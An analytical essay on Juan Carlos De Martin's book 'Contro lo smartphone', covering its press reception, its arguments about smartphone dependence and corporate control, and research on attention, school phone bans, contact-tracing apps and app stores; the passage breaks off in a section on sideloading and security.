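# Juan Carlos De Martin's "Contro lo smartphone" and its case for democratic technology

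## The book, its author and its reception in the Italian press

*Contro lo smartphone. Per una tecnologia più democratica* ("Against the smartphone: for a more democratic technology") is a book by Juan Carlos De Martin, professor of computer engineering at the Politecnico di Torino. The publisher add editore released it on 22 September 2023. De Martin argues that people can now hardly live without a smartphone, that few of them understand what it does, and that two American companies, Apple and Google, largely decide how it works. He wants smartphones to be designed differently and governed by different rules, and he wants people to be free to do without them, but he does not propose abolishing them.

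Readers need three terms to follow De Martin's argument. An operating system is the software that controls what a phone's user and apps can do, and on almost all phones it is Apple's iOS or Google's Android. An app is a program for a particular purpose, such as banking or messaging, and it can use the phone's camera, microphone or location only as far as the operating system allows. An app store is the shop, run by the operating system's owner, from which nearly all users install their apps. A company like Samsung can therefore design and sell a phone while Google decides much of what happens on it.

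### The author and the making of the book

De Martin was born in Argentina, where his Italian parents were working. He worked for the University of California and the chipmaker Texas Instruments, and has more than 150 scientific publications and patents, according to *Contro lo smartphone* (2023), a newitalianbooks catalogue entry for foreign publishers. In 2006 he co-founded the Nexa Center for Internet and Society, a research centre at the Politecnico, which he still co-directs. He has been associated with Harvard since 2011, sits on the scientific council of the encyclopedia publisher Treccani, and founded Biennale Tecnologia, a public festival in Turin on technology and society. His first book, *Università futura* (2017), was about universities in the digital age.

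De Martin had been writing about phones long before this book. In *Qui ci vuole una costituzione dei diritti digitali* ("This calls for a constitution of digital rights"), an article for the Turin daily La Stampa, De Martin (2012) described smartphones as tiny computers that also make calls. Centro Nexa's *Juan Carlos De Martin*, a running list of his work, includes a talk called "Contro lo smartphone" that he gave at a science festival in October 2022, almost a year before the book came out.

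The printed book is 200 pages long, cost 18 euros and has a preface by Gustavo Zagrebelsky, a jurist and former president of Italy's Constitutional Court. In a message to Nexa's mailing list, headed *Contro lo smartphone*, De Martin described his aim as a kind of political economy of the smartphone as it actually exists, together with possible alternatives. He also promised to release the text after a year under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and share it. Bergantino, Nexa's communication manager, later sent the list a download link for the free edition in a notice also headed *Contro lo smartphone*. In *Serie di podcast "Contro lo smartphone"*, Bergantino told subscribers about a five-part podcast that follows the order of the book.

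De Martin begins with the phone's components and what each one does. He then covers its history, production and disposal, its consequences for people and the environment, and who controls it, and he closes with a twenty-point manifesto. The chapters on components and production take up nearly eighty pages, about half the text, which is unusual for a polemic and explains why so many readers praised the book for its information.

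Five days before publication, De Martin summarized the book's argument in four charges in *Nemico smartphone* ("Enemy smartphone"), an article for the national daily la Repubblica. First, the smartphone has become necessary. Without it people find it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to work, study, bank, travel or deal with the state, and De Martin asks whether a person's rights should depend on owning a machine. Second, it is becoming the only way to do many things, which makes society fragile, since a solar storm or another disruption of the internet would stop all of them at once. Third, it is opaque and unfaithful. He calls it a *macchina infedele*, a machine that serves interests other than its owner's, out of the owner's sight, because it gathers data on where its users are, whether they are walking or climbing stairs, and which apps they have open, mostly without their knowledge.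 Fourth, a handful of large companies control how it is configured now and how it will develop.

The last charge shifts a little over the course of the article. De Martin first asks who benefits, and answers that users do, but from the bottom of the value chain, while their data flow to Apple, Google and the few apps on which people spend most of their time. By the closing paragraph he is asking who decides how the machine works. This is a different complaint, because TikTok, which is on his list of apps, can collect a great deal of data without having any say over the operating system. De Martin needs the point about design to conclude that the smartphone did not have to turn out this way. He also grants that the device is extraordinarily useful, and for lack of space he leaves its psychological, physical, environmental and labour effects out of the four charges. Much of the Italian press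 then wrote about those same effects.

### What De Martin told the newspapers

In much of the coverage, De Martin speaks for himself. The first interview appeared in Vita, a magazine about the non-profit sector, and its web link includes the words "against smartphones no, but watch out". On the day the book was published, Il Venerdì, la Repubblica's Friday magazine, ran Michele Gravino's interview with him, *Un altro telefonino è possibile (forse)* (Gravino, 2023). Gravino began by admitting that he had used a smartphone to arrange and record the interview and to read some of the proofs.

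De Martin described the history of computing in terms of power. The earliest computers belonged to governments, and technicians in white coats ran them. The personal computer came out of the libertarian 1970s, and its owner could take it apart and install anything on it. Smartphone owners believe they have the same control, but Apple and Google limit it by controlling both the operating systems and the market for apps. De Martin said that he uses a smartphone like everybody else and could not do without it. The only personal advice he gave was to turn off notifications, which had been driving him mad.

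Gravino challenged De Martin once, over his suggestion that it should be easier to switch off the microphone that he said listens to conversations to personalise advertising. De Martin had presented this as a small improvement that would hurt nobody much. Gravino had heard for years that the idea of phones listening in was paranoia, and asked whether it really happened. De Martin replied that it was possible, and that only recent versions of the operating systems let users disable the function. This is weaker than his original claim, because a phone's ability to listen does not show that advertisers use what it hears, and he offered no evidence that they do.

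The interview in Il Giorno (2023), a Milan daily, is almost entirely about children. The interviewer, Simona Ballatore, opened with a local screening in which two in three pupils had sight problems, and asked whether the smartphone was partly to blame. De Martin said that excessive use certainly has physical and psychological consequences. According to a graphic on the same page, the screening covered 225 pupils with learning disorders, who are not a representative sample of Milan's children, but neither of them mentioned this. De Martin recommended that children get a phone as late as possible, ideally not before the second year of middle school, and that schools progressively limit or exclude it. He said that it was impossible to abolish the smartphone but possible to regulate it.

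His later writing leans more towards redesign. In Il Manifesto, a left-wing national daily, he published "Smartphone, cambiare prima di vietare" ("change it before banning it") in December 2024 and a parallel article on social media and minors a year later. He has also widened the subject in *Le Big Tech minacciano la democrazia* (2025), an interview with Enrico Mingori for the news magazine TPI. There he describes the "computerisation of the world", a process that began eighty years ago with the American computer ENIAC and has sped up over the last fifteen years as computers have entered televisions, cameras and phones. He now treats the two phone operating systems as one of several examples of Europe's dependence on the United States. He says that no public or private body is independent unless it controls the infrastructure that transmits, stores and processes its information, and that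 European governments gave up that control. He discusses artificial intelligence in only one answer, where he names military use and the surveillance of citizens as his worries.

Il Giorno's coverage portrays De Martin as a critic of screens in childhood, while TPI's presents him as a writer on geopolitics. The difference comes partly from the interviewers' questions, but the book covers both subjects, and the reviewers also had to decide which mattered more.

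### The reviews

The earliest response, by Claudio Baroni in the Giornale di Brescia (2023), came out two days before the book and is closer to a paraphrase of De Martin's la Repubblica article than to a review. Baroni adds Italian examples to show how far a citizen's standing already depends on the phone, listing Spid (the login that Italians use for public services), the government's Io app, digital signatures and mobile banking. He also claims, as De Martin's article does not, that others can monitor what people do and where they are even when the phone is off. He concludes that much depends on the machine but much more on ourselves, a view De Martin would probably not accept. Asked by TPI what ordinary citizens could do, De Martin said that they could try to understand their devices better, but that politics had to protect them upstream, by law.

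La Civiltà Cattolica, the Jesuit journal published in Rome, gave the fullest summary. Its reviewer devotes most of the space to harms, from neck pain and poor sleep to depression among the young and the damage done by mining, before turning to power, which the reviewer nevertheless calls the most disturbing aspect. The example is the pandemic, when governments wanted contact-tracing apps and Apple and Google set the rules. The reviewer blurs a distinction on which De Martin's argument about control depends, writing that two American firms designed the world's six billion smartphones. The two firms designed the operating systems, but dozens of manufacturers design the phones. The review is favourable throughout, and the reviewer expects some of the twenty points to become law soon and others to take longer.

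Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris who studies digital labour, sees control as the central question. In his review for Il Manifesto, which he translated as *Against the Smartphone* (2024), he raises no objections to the book and praises De Martin for never losing sight of how people might manage and rebalance their dependence on the device. He thinks the central chapters are thorough enough for university courses, and he likes the changes of register, from a personal prologue inspired by the French poet and digital activist Philippe Aigrain to the political manifesto at the end. Casilli groups the book with Jack Qiu's *Goodbye iSlave*, on Apple's production chains, Christian Fuchs's work on the international division of labour, and Kate Crawford's work on the land, labour and data behind artificial intelligence. In his account, these writers all pay attention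 to the workers and natural resources behind the gadget. He distinguishes the book from self-help manuals on phone addiction and from the "invectives" of the French philosopher Éric Sadin.

Giulio De Petra discussed the book in Rome on 13 May 2024, at a presentation organised by a left-wing research centre and a network concerned with inequality. The event's flyer, *Contro lo smartphone* (Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, 2024), lists him as a discussant with Maurizio Mazzoneschi and Teresa Numerico. In the text of his talk, *La macchina più utilizzata nella storia dell'umanità*, De Petra (2024) calls the book political, and not only in its chapter on control. He extends De Martin's description of the phone as the emblem of a specific form of globalised capitalism, arguing that textiles marked the birth of capitalism, the car its expansion, and the smartphone (he insists on the smartphone,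 not the computer) its digital age. He would like to see more research on what that specific form is. He also takes from the book the principle that the decisive thing to examine in a device is what its maker chose not to let it do.

De Petra said that rules are not enough and sometimes create a dangerous illusion of governing companies that are much stronger than the regulators. He argued that rules help only where a critical awareness of digital technology has spread well beyond the experts. He presented this as his own centre's position and praised De Martin for writing in a language that could spread such awareness. But his argument also applies to the book, which ends with a list of demands that mostly need legislators to act. If De Petra is right, winning those laws would achieve less than the list suggests.

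La Civiltà Cattolica and Archivio teologico Torinese, a theological journal, are the two religious periodicals that reviewed the book. The latter published Simonini's three-page review, *J.C. De Martin, Contro lo smartphone* (2024). Maddalena Valle recommended De Martin's book in *Abitare il futuro tra IA, social e Media Education* (spring 2026), an issue of the book-advice magazine Megliounlibro, as an essay rich in data that makes readers more aware of how they use their phones. She says the last pages deal with addiction and distraction, and does not mention the manifesto.

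No hostile review of the book is known. The closest is a response by Luigi Migliorini, a columnist for the Corriere del Veneto, to a talk De Martin gave in October 2024 in Badia Polesine, a small town in the Veneto. Migliorini had been unable to attend the talk, which drew a large and interested audience according to Saretto (2024), in *Smartphone e oscuri segreti*. The day before that report, he offered himself as the smartphone's *difensore d'ufficio*, its court-appointed lawyer. He described a debate on liberalism in which an opponent cited the philosopher Robert Nozick in support of a minimal state. Migliorini checked his phone under the table, confirmed that Nozick had revised those views in a later book, and won the point. He saw no reason to oppose a tool that gives people more chances to gain knowledge. But De Martin concedes that the phone is useful, and Migliorini does not address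 dependence, fragility, data or control.

This favourable record deserves some caution. Casilli is a research associate of the Nexa Center, which De Martin co-directs, and was writing in a newspaper to which De Martin contributes. De Petra spoke at an event held to present the book. Many of the surviving press cuttings are on Nexa's website, and several more are on the publisher's. Neither organisation has much reason to collect attacks, although the publisher's site does include Migliorini's column. La Civiltà Cattolica's review is probably the best evidence of how the book struck an outsider.

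### What "contro" means

De Martin told Gravino that he had chosen the title himself, from the beginning, to give readers a *piccola scossa*, a small jolt, about something everyone was accepting passively. He had wanted the subtitle just as much. He objected to the way the smartphone had developed over fifteen years, not to the smartphone itself. La Civiltà Cattolica's reviewer understood him the same way, writing that the point is not to put an invention on trial. De Petra, who called the title beautiful, read it more combatively, as a call for a kind of opposition that produces knowledge.

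Casilli draws on a second meaning of *contro* in the title, which, like the English "against", can mean physical contact as well as hostility. He pictures the phone and its user as two people holding each other, body against body. He writes that they live in a symbiosis that rules out rejection, though the user is still responsible for denouncing what is wrong with it.

This picture suits how most people live now, De Martin included, but it fits his demands less well, because he wants people to be free to let go of the phone. De Petra thought the most important lines in the book were the ones just before the twenty points, where De Martin asks for an explicit right to do without a smartphone, or any other personal machine, in every dealing with the state and in all essential private activities. De Martin told Gravino that he would insist on this right even if phones became more transparent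 and more faithful than they are, because no device should become a compulsory extension of the human body.

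## Why the smartphone is hard to refuse, and what it costs

De Martin wants a right to do without a smartphone because he thinks people have already lost the practical freedom to refuse one, although no law took it from them. He describes this de facto necessity as the result of ordinary decisions. People buy smartphones because they are useful. Once most people have one, banks, shops and public offices plan as if everybody did, on the grounds that *dal momento che tutti hanno lo smartphone* ("since everyone has a smartphone"). An app costs less to run than a counter, so they put their money into the app, and the counter becomes slower or further away. More customers switch to the app, until so few use the counter that closing it looks reasonable, and the remaining holdouts buy a smartphone.

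If this is right, "nobody forces you to have one" is a weak reply, because a customer who uses the app for convenience makes the local branch a little harder to justify, and that hurts the neighbour who preferred the branch. In la Repubblica, De Martin called the phone a digital organ and wrote that people without it are becoming *cittadini di serie B*, second-class citizens. He put the question in general terms because a watch, a ring, glasses or a chip under the skin might one day replace the phone.

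### Italy in 2026, and the precedent of the car

Italian banking fits this account fairly well. Banks had about 34,000 branches in 2008 and fewer than 20,000 at the end of 2024. The closures began before most Italians owned a smartphone, and mergers explain some of them, but the phone sped them up. Since 2019, EU payment rules have also required banks to check a customer's identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a device. Small code generators on a keyring would satisfy the rules, but many Italian banks have replaced them with an app.

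Public services are easier to use without a smartphone. Since October 2021 Italians have logged in to government websites with an electronic identity card, a services card or Spid. Spid usually requires a code from an app or a text message, while the identity card also works with a computer and a card reader. So a determined person can manage without a smartphone, but it takes more equipment and patience than most people have.

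Digital identity wallets could make the smartphone harder to refuse. A wallet is an app that holds official documents and can prove facts about its owner, such as age or the right to drive. Italy opened its own, inside the Io app, to everyone in December 2024, starting with the driving licence, the health card and the European disability card. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026, but makes its use voluntary and forbids restricting or disadvantaging people who do not use it. On paper, this stops the process De Martin describes at the point where the alternatives get worse. But a public office can still cut its opening hours to save money, which will leave people without a phone worse off even though nobody set out to restrict them.

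Some companies have already gone further. In November 2025, Ryanair, Italy's largest airline by passengers, stopped accepting home-printed boarding passes and replaced them with passes in its app. Passengers without a smartphone can still get a free pass at the airport if they have checked in online.

De Martin also claims that no earlier machine became as indispensable to individuals as the smartphone, and says that the wristwatch and the car were widespread but less necessary. He is right about the wristwatch, but the car is a much closer precedent than he allows. Italy has about 700 cars for every 1,000 inhabitants. As cars spread, shops and workplaces moved to where drivers could reach them, buses lost passengers, and bus companies then cut routes. In 1973 the philosopher Ivan Illich called this a radical monopoly, in which a product reshapes its surroundings until people can hardly live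 without it. In the United States the driving licence became the usual proof of identity, and states now issue separate identity cards to people who do not drive.

Smartphones still differ from cars. A household can share a car, and a friend can give someone a lift, but a phone that carries one person's identity and fingerprint is hard to share. Someone can also avoid needing a car by moving to a city centre, whereas the bank's app is the same everywhere. De Martin is therefore right about how many parts of life depend on one personal machine, but wrong that nothing similar had happened before. The example of the car arguably helps his case, since it shows that the process is real and very hard to undo once people have built towns around cars.

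De Martin supports his warning about fragility by citing the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, which exposed supply systems with nothing in reserve. He thinks they should have taught governments to value robustness above efficiency. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 exposed a similar weakness in relying on phones. Mobile networks and card payments failed, while people with cash could still buy food.

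### How apps hold attention

Italian has one word, *dipendenza*, for both dependence and addiction, and De Martin's argument involves both. Someone who cannot pay a bill without the bank's app depends on the phone without being addicted to it. When De Martin told Il Giorno that the smartphone is a machine designed to create *dipendenza*, he was talking about attention capture, the design of apps to keep people using them longer so that the owners can sell their attention to advertisers. Dependence makes distracting apps harder to avoid, because a person who needs the phone for the bank and the train cannot use the simplest defence, which is to leave it at home.

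Apps capture attention first through notifications, which bring people back after they have closed the app. The app then shows them a feed of posts ordered by software. The software estimates how likely the user is to click on each post, comment on it or keep watching. It puts the posts with the highest scores at the top and uses what the user does next to improve its estimates. A post can score highly even if the user isn't glad to have seen it, because angry comments also count as reactions.

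De Martin compares refreshing a feed to playing a slot machine. Gamblers would soon lose interest if they won a small sum on exactly every tenth pull, but unpredictable wins keep them playing. Similarly, people keep refreshing a feed because most posts are dull but any one of them might not be. The comparison explains the habit, but it does not establish that users are addicts in the medical sense. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling and gaming disorders but not smartphone addiction.

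Companies are competing for a large part of people's day. De Martin puts average smartphone use at five hours a day in 2022, which La Civiltà Cattolica calculates is a third of people's waking time. He told Il Giorno that three quarters of phone time goes to social media. Because the hours in a day are limited, a company that gave up notifications and ranked feeds would lose users' time to competitors that kept them. This is a reason to doubt that any company will give them up voluntarily.

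Some of the best evidence that ranking keeps people on a platform longer comes from an experiment that people usually cite for its main subject, political attitudes. In the autumn of 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent markedly less time on both platforms, and their political attitudes hardly changed.

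### News and political opinion

De Martin reports those findings, which appeared in *Science* in July 2023 with two related papers; a fourth was published in *Nature*. He deserves credit for reporting them, since they weaken a familiar charge against social media. In the *Nature* paper, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and showed some of them about a third less content from like-minded sources. They found no measurable effect on polarisation or on belief in false claims. Another of the experiments removed reshared posts, which lowered people's knowledge of the news but did not detectably change their opinions.

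These experiments lasted about three months, in one country, during an election in which most people had already made up their minds. We can learn little from them about what fifteen years of ranked feeds have done to a whole society, or to newspapers that lost their readers and advertising to these feeds. Other researchers later pointed out in *Science* that Meta, which owns both platforms, had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to reduce unreliable news. The ordinary feed used for comparison therefore contained less of it than usual. Even so, anyone who claims that ranked feeds quickly change people's politics has to explain why these studies did not detect such a change.

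### Concentration and well-being

The most relevant new evidence on how the phone affects the mind is an experiment that De Martin could not have used. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They randomly assigned some to start at once and others to start two weeks later, as a comparison group. According to AARP, the American association for older people, the experiment included 467 adults aged 18 to 74, who could still call and text. Castelo told AARP that the app in effect turned smartphones into flip phones.

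Daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161, then rose to 265 once participants had the internet again. Sustained attention, which Castelo and colleagues measured with a computer test and self-reports, improved by as much as it typically declines over ten years of ageing. Participants also reported better moods and fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, and spent more time exercising, being outdoors and socialising.

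The size of the benefit is less certain. Castelo and colleagues write that the effect on depression (0.56 on a standardised scale) was larger than the average effect of antidepressants. But that figure comes from comparing the same people before and after, while antidepressant trials compare patients on the drug with patients on a placebo, who usually improve as well. No placebo exists for losing the internet, and participants knew what the study was about. *Blocking internet on mobile devices for two weeks improves subjective well being* also reports that 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes. If the block did nothing, and each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, 87.5% would improve on at least one by chance.

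Only 57% of participants installed the blocking app, and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Ferdinand notes in an article on the trial that those who kept it up for at least ten days had started with better mental health and attention. People who complied only partly also improved, though by less, according to Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025). The dropout is relevant to De Martin's argument because most participants did not manage two weeks even though they had volunteered. The figures don't show whether they missed their feeds or needed a map and a bank, because the app blocked all of these together.

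Using a smartphone less may be better than giving it up. A German experiment, *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, assigned people to give up their smartphones for a week, to use them for an hour less each day, or to carry on as usual. Both changes raised life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. Participants reported their own phone use, which people estimate poorly. Still, the result fits the case for a better smartphone more than the case for having none.

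A phone may also distract people merely by being in the room. Adrian Ward and his colleagues reported in 2017 that people did worse on tests of memory and reasoning with their own phone on the desk than with it in another room, even when they did not touch it. They called this "brain drain". Skowronek, Seifert and Lindberg (2023), in *The mere presence of a smartphone reduces basal attentional performance*, found a similar effect on a concentration test among people aged 20 to 34. Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, combined 43 effects from 22 studies and found a negative effect overall, with large differences between studies. But they counted phone use together with mere presence, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of presence. Other studies have found no effect or inconsistent ones, according to the literature survey in *Phone in the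 Room, Mind on the Roam*. An effect of presence alone is plausible, but it is probably small and too unreliable to give De Martin's case much support.

### Children and schools

De Martin told Il Giorno that the worst psychological effects appear among adolescents, and that since about 2012, as smartphones spread, depression has risen and school results have fallen. This timing is weak evidence, because many other things changed in those years. Studies of individual teenagers give somewhat better evidence. The four studies of attention in the review *The Impact of Smartphone Use on Brain Function in Adolescence* all link more screen time to more attention difficulties, but children who struggle to concentrate may also be drawn to screens, and this kind of study cannot separate the two explanations. A second review, *Digital distraction and adolescent development*, attributes the field's mixed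 findings to differences in what young people use the phone for, when, and at what age.

In July 2023 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, asked that schools use technology only where it supports learning. De Martin overstates this as a call to ban smartphones in all schools, and La Civiltà Cattolica repeats the error. UNESCO's report noted that fewer than one in four countries banned phones in schools. It said a ban could be legitimate where technology harmed learning or well-being, but added that dealing with the risks might take more than a ban. Many others read the report as De Martin did, and The Guardian's headline at the time announced a call for a global ban.

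UNESCO had not called for a ban on phones in schools, but by its count 79 education systems had some form of ban by the end of 2024. Italy excluded phones from primary and middle schools in 2024 and extended the rule to upper secondary schools in 2025, which is close to what De Martin had recommended.

The largest test of such bans so far gives them only modest support. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, studied American schools that made pupils lock their phones in pouches during the day. Their data cover about 4,600 schools, according to The 74's *Five Things to Know About Largest Cell Phone Ban Study* (2026). Because schools adopted the pouches in different years, the researchers could compare changes in results at schools that had just adopted them with changes over the same period at schools that had not.

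Teachers' reports and location signals from phones both confirmed that the pouches reduced phone use. Average test scores barely changed. Allcott and colleagues found a modest gain in high schools, mainly in mathematics, and a small loss in middle schools. The researchers suggested that younger pupils may have found other ways to be disruptive, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. In the first year, disciplinary incidents rose and pupils felt worse, but later the disciplinary problems faded and pupils felt better than they had before the pouches. Teachers noticed fewer distractions, but pupils did not report paying more attention in class or seeing less online bullying.

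An earlier study by David Figlio and Umut Özek was more encouraging about marks. In one large Florida district that banned phones for the whole school day, suspensions rose in the first year and test scores improved modestly in the second, according to Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025). The national study deserves more weight, because one district can easily differ from the national average. Together, the studies suggest that schools have decent reasons to put phones away, but that parents should not expect much better marks. Neither study tests De Martin's other recommendation, that children should get a phone later, because the pupils took theirs back at the end of the day.

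### The body

The evidence is stronger for some of the book's physical harms than for others. Heavy users report more neck pain, and people who use phones in bed sleep worse, though staying up late probably matters at least as much as the blue light that De Martin emphasises. Close work and too little time outdoors contribute to short sight in children, and phones can encourage both. The evidence on "trigger finger", in which the thumb locks when bent, is thinner. The warning about early cataracts and retinal damage, which La Civiltà Cattolica cites from the book, looks wrong. Screens give off far less blue light than the daytime sky, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology finds no evidence that blue light from screens damages the eye.

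### What other people pay

The harms described so far fall mostly on people who use the phone. De Martin's chapters on production and disposal concern people who may gain little or nothing from it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt, a metal in many phone batteries. Most of it comes from industrial mines, but people dig some of it by hand, and in 2016 Amnesty International documented children among them. Electric cars overtook phones as the largest use of cobalt in 2021. Phone makers can still choose their suppliers, and buyers have almost no way to check them.

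Assembly raises a similar problem. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, assembles most iPhones, largely in China. In 2010 a series of suicides among its workers drew attention to long shifts and harsh discipline, and Foxconn responded by raising wages and putting nets around its buildings. In November 2022 workers at Foxconn's Zhengzhou plant clashed with police over pay and pandemic restrictions. Apple does not employ these workers, but it sets the prices and deadlines Foxconn works under.

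Most discarded electronics are not properly recycled. De Martin cites a figure of 17% for the share of the world's electronic waste that was in 2019. By 2022 the share had risen to about 22%, but total waste had also grown, from 54 to 62 million tonnes, so the amount not properly recycled increased. These figures include refrigerators and televisions, and phones make up only a small part of the weight. Phones matter more for the metals they contain, because any that aren't recovered have to be replaced by mining.

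The clearest argument for keeping a phone longer is the energy used to make it. According to the figures De Martin uses, making a phone takes about 136 kilowatt-hours (kWh), while charging it takes 3 to 7 kWh a year. Over two years, which the book gives as a phone's average life, charging adds 6 to 14 kWh, so manufacture accounts for 91% to 96% of the total. This total excludes the electricity used by the networks and data centres the phone relies on, for example when someone watches a video.

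If the owner keeps the phone for four years instead of two, the energy used to make it, spread over its life, falls from 68 kWh a year to 34, a saving of 34 kWh a year. A phone that needed no charging would save at most 7 kWh a year, about a fifth as much.

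## Who controls the phone, its apps and its data

People can keep an old personal computer going for years by adding memory or replacing Windows with Linux, a free operating system, but they can rarely do either with a phone. De Martin bases his account of control on this difference. Owners of personal computers were free to alter the hardware, change the operating system and install any program, and smartphones restrict all three freedoms. Manufacturers glue phones shut and solder the memory in place, most phones will not start with an operating system their maker has not approved, and nearly every iPhone app comes through Apple's store. In a passage that De Petra quoted in Rome, De Martin calls the smartphone the "neoliberal descendant" of the anarchic personal computer of the 1970s.

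De Martin thinks companies chose to limit people's control over their phones. In la Repubblica, he wrote that people only need to want something different. Apple's products support his view. Apple put the same M1 chip into a laptop in 2020 and an iPad in 2021. The laptop's owner could install programs from any website, while the iPad's owner had to use the App Store, so the difference was not due to the chip.

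The argument is weaker for hardware, because glue and solder also make phones thinner and more water-resistant. It also depends on De Martin treating the personal computer, rather than earlier mobile phones, as the smartphone's ancestor. Before 2007 network operators decided most of what a mobile phone could do, and the smartphone gave people more freedom than those phones did. But it has replaced the personal computer for many people, and some younger users have never owned a machine with the freedoms of a personal computer.

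### Chips and operating systems

Governments and a few specialised firms control the materials and chips that phones need, and phone owners have no say in their decisions. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in phone speakers and vibration motors. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print them. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, then one of the world's largest phone makers. It had already cut Huawei's new phones off from Google's apps in 2019.

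Huawei responded by developing its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which now has a large share of the Chinese market. So a third system is possible, but HarmonyOS required an enormous company and a home market where Google's services were already missing.

Elsewhere, Apple and Google decide which functions an app may use and which settings are on by default. They can change these rules on phones already sold by sending an update. Anyone may copy Android's basic code, but a manufacturer that wants Google's app store and maps must sign Google's contracts and pass its compatibility tests. iPhone owners have no alternative system, but owners of some Android phones can install an independent version of Android such as GrapheneOS. Some banking apps don't run on it.

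### The contact-tracing apps of 2020

In the spring of 2020 governments discovered that these rules applied to them too. They wanted apps that would warn people who had been close to someone with Covid-19. Hoepman (2020) explains in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* that each phone would broadcast a random code over Bluetooth, a short-range radio, and change it every 10 to 20 minutes. It would also store the codes it received from phones within a metre or two.

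The dispute was about what should happen when someone tested positive. In a centralised system, that person's phone sends the health authority the codes it has *received*, and the authority works out whom the person met. In a decentralised system, the phone uploads only the codes it has *sent*. Every other phone downloads these and checks them against the codes it has received, so the authority never learns who met whom.

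According to NDTV, France, Britain and Norway wanted central storage because they thought it would help them contain the epidemic. But the apps had to use Bluetooth while the phone was locked, and Apple did not let ordinary apps do that. In April 2020 Apple and Google announced their own system, built into iOS and Android, for health authorities that accepted a decentralised design.

Britain first tried to build an app without the companies' system. When the government abandoned the app that June, The Conversation reported that it recognised only about 4% of iPhones in some circumstances, against about 75% of Android phones. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, blamed Apple for refusing to negotiate. France's digital minister, Cédric O, complained that Apple could have made the French app work better but had not wanted to. 9to5Mac's *France issues misleading statement that Apple refuses to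 help with contact tracing* pointed out that France had just turned down the system Apple was offering. France launched its centralised app anyway, and after three weeks it had warned 14 people. Germany had already switched to the decentralised design, Italy's Immuni app used the companies' system from launch, and Britain and Norway later adopted it.

Besides setting conditions on storage, Apple and Google barred these apps from collecting location data. *CoVista* (2020), a proposal for tracing contacts through places as well as people, describes the companies as "essentially dictating public policy" by doing so. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales for breaking this rule. The update would have let people who tested positive choose to share the list of pubs and other venues where they had checked in.

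The companies' design protected privacy better than a centralised one. According to *SpreadMeNot* (2020), anyone who held the authority's keys under Europe's main centralised proposal could have tracked every registered citizen. Singapore's government had promised to use its centralised app's data only for tracing, but admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. But Hoepman worries that Apple and Google's design placed a dormant tool for mass surveillance inside the operating system, where only the two companies control it.

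Health officials could not use the design to follow the wider spread of the virus or spot patterns, as TechCentral reported. De Petra goes much further and says that the duopoly obstructed apps that could have saved many lives, but the evidence for this is thin. Five American states launched apps that used satellite location instead of the companies' system, and few people installed them, according to Lawfare's *What Ever Happened to Digital Contact Tracing?* Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that the second British app, built on the companies' system, prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in the last three months of 2020. A centralised app with full access to Bluetooth might have prevented more, but nobody was able to try one on iPhones.

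The better objection is about who had the authority to decide. Ilves's *Why are Google and Apple dictating how European democracies fight coronavirus?*, an article that circulated on Nexa's mailing list, called the design well-intentioned but complained that European governments had no say in it. The European Parliament had itself called for decentralised storage in April 2020, though, so Apple and Google were enforcing what one elected body wanted against the wishes of several others. They probably chose well, but if they had chosen badly, no European government could have overruled them in time to matter.

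### The app stores

Ordinary developers face the same imbalance. The owner of an app store can refuse an app, remove it, and take a share of what it earns. Apple's standard commission on digital sales is 30%. By the book's figures, Apple's store took in about $85 billion in 2021, and Apple kept about $22 billion. That share, 26%, is below the standard rate because Apple charges only 15% to small developers and on long-running subscriptions. Apple takes no commission on goods from shops or on taxi rides, so the commission falls mainly on games, music, video and other digital services, some of which compete with Apple's own.

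In return, Apple provides services including payment handling, distribution and a check on each app, but the price looks high. When the game company Epic sued Apple, Epic's expert witness estimated that the App Store's operating margin was above 75%, a figure Apple disputed.

De Martin also cites two apps that Apple removed to show that a store's owner decides what people may read and play. Metadata+ alerted users whenever the press reported a deadly American drone strike. Apple removed it in 2015 for "excessively crude or objectionable content". Phone Story, a game by the Italian designer Paolo Pedercini, makes players force children to work in mines in Congo and catch workers who jump from a factory roof. Apple removed it in 2011, within days of approving it. Android users could still install it, which suggests that one company's objections matter much less when people have another way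 to get an app.

In China the government makes many of these decisions. Apple removed apps for getting round internet censorship from its Chinese store in 2017, and WhatsApp in 2024. Apple says it has to obey the law in countries where it operates. That is reasonable, but Apple also chose to make its store the only way to install apps on the phone, which gives any government a single company to put pressure on. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the American attorney general demanded it.

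### Does security require a closed phone?

Apple and Google defend their control mainly as a security measure. A phone gives access to its owner's bank account, messages and identity, and criminals try to trick people into installing malware, software that steals from them or spies on them. Sideloading, or installing an app from outside the official store, bypasses the store's checks. Google says malware is 90 times more prevalent in sideloaded sources than on Google Play, according to a daily.dev summary of its announcement.

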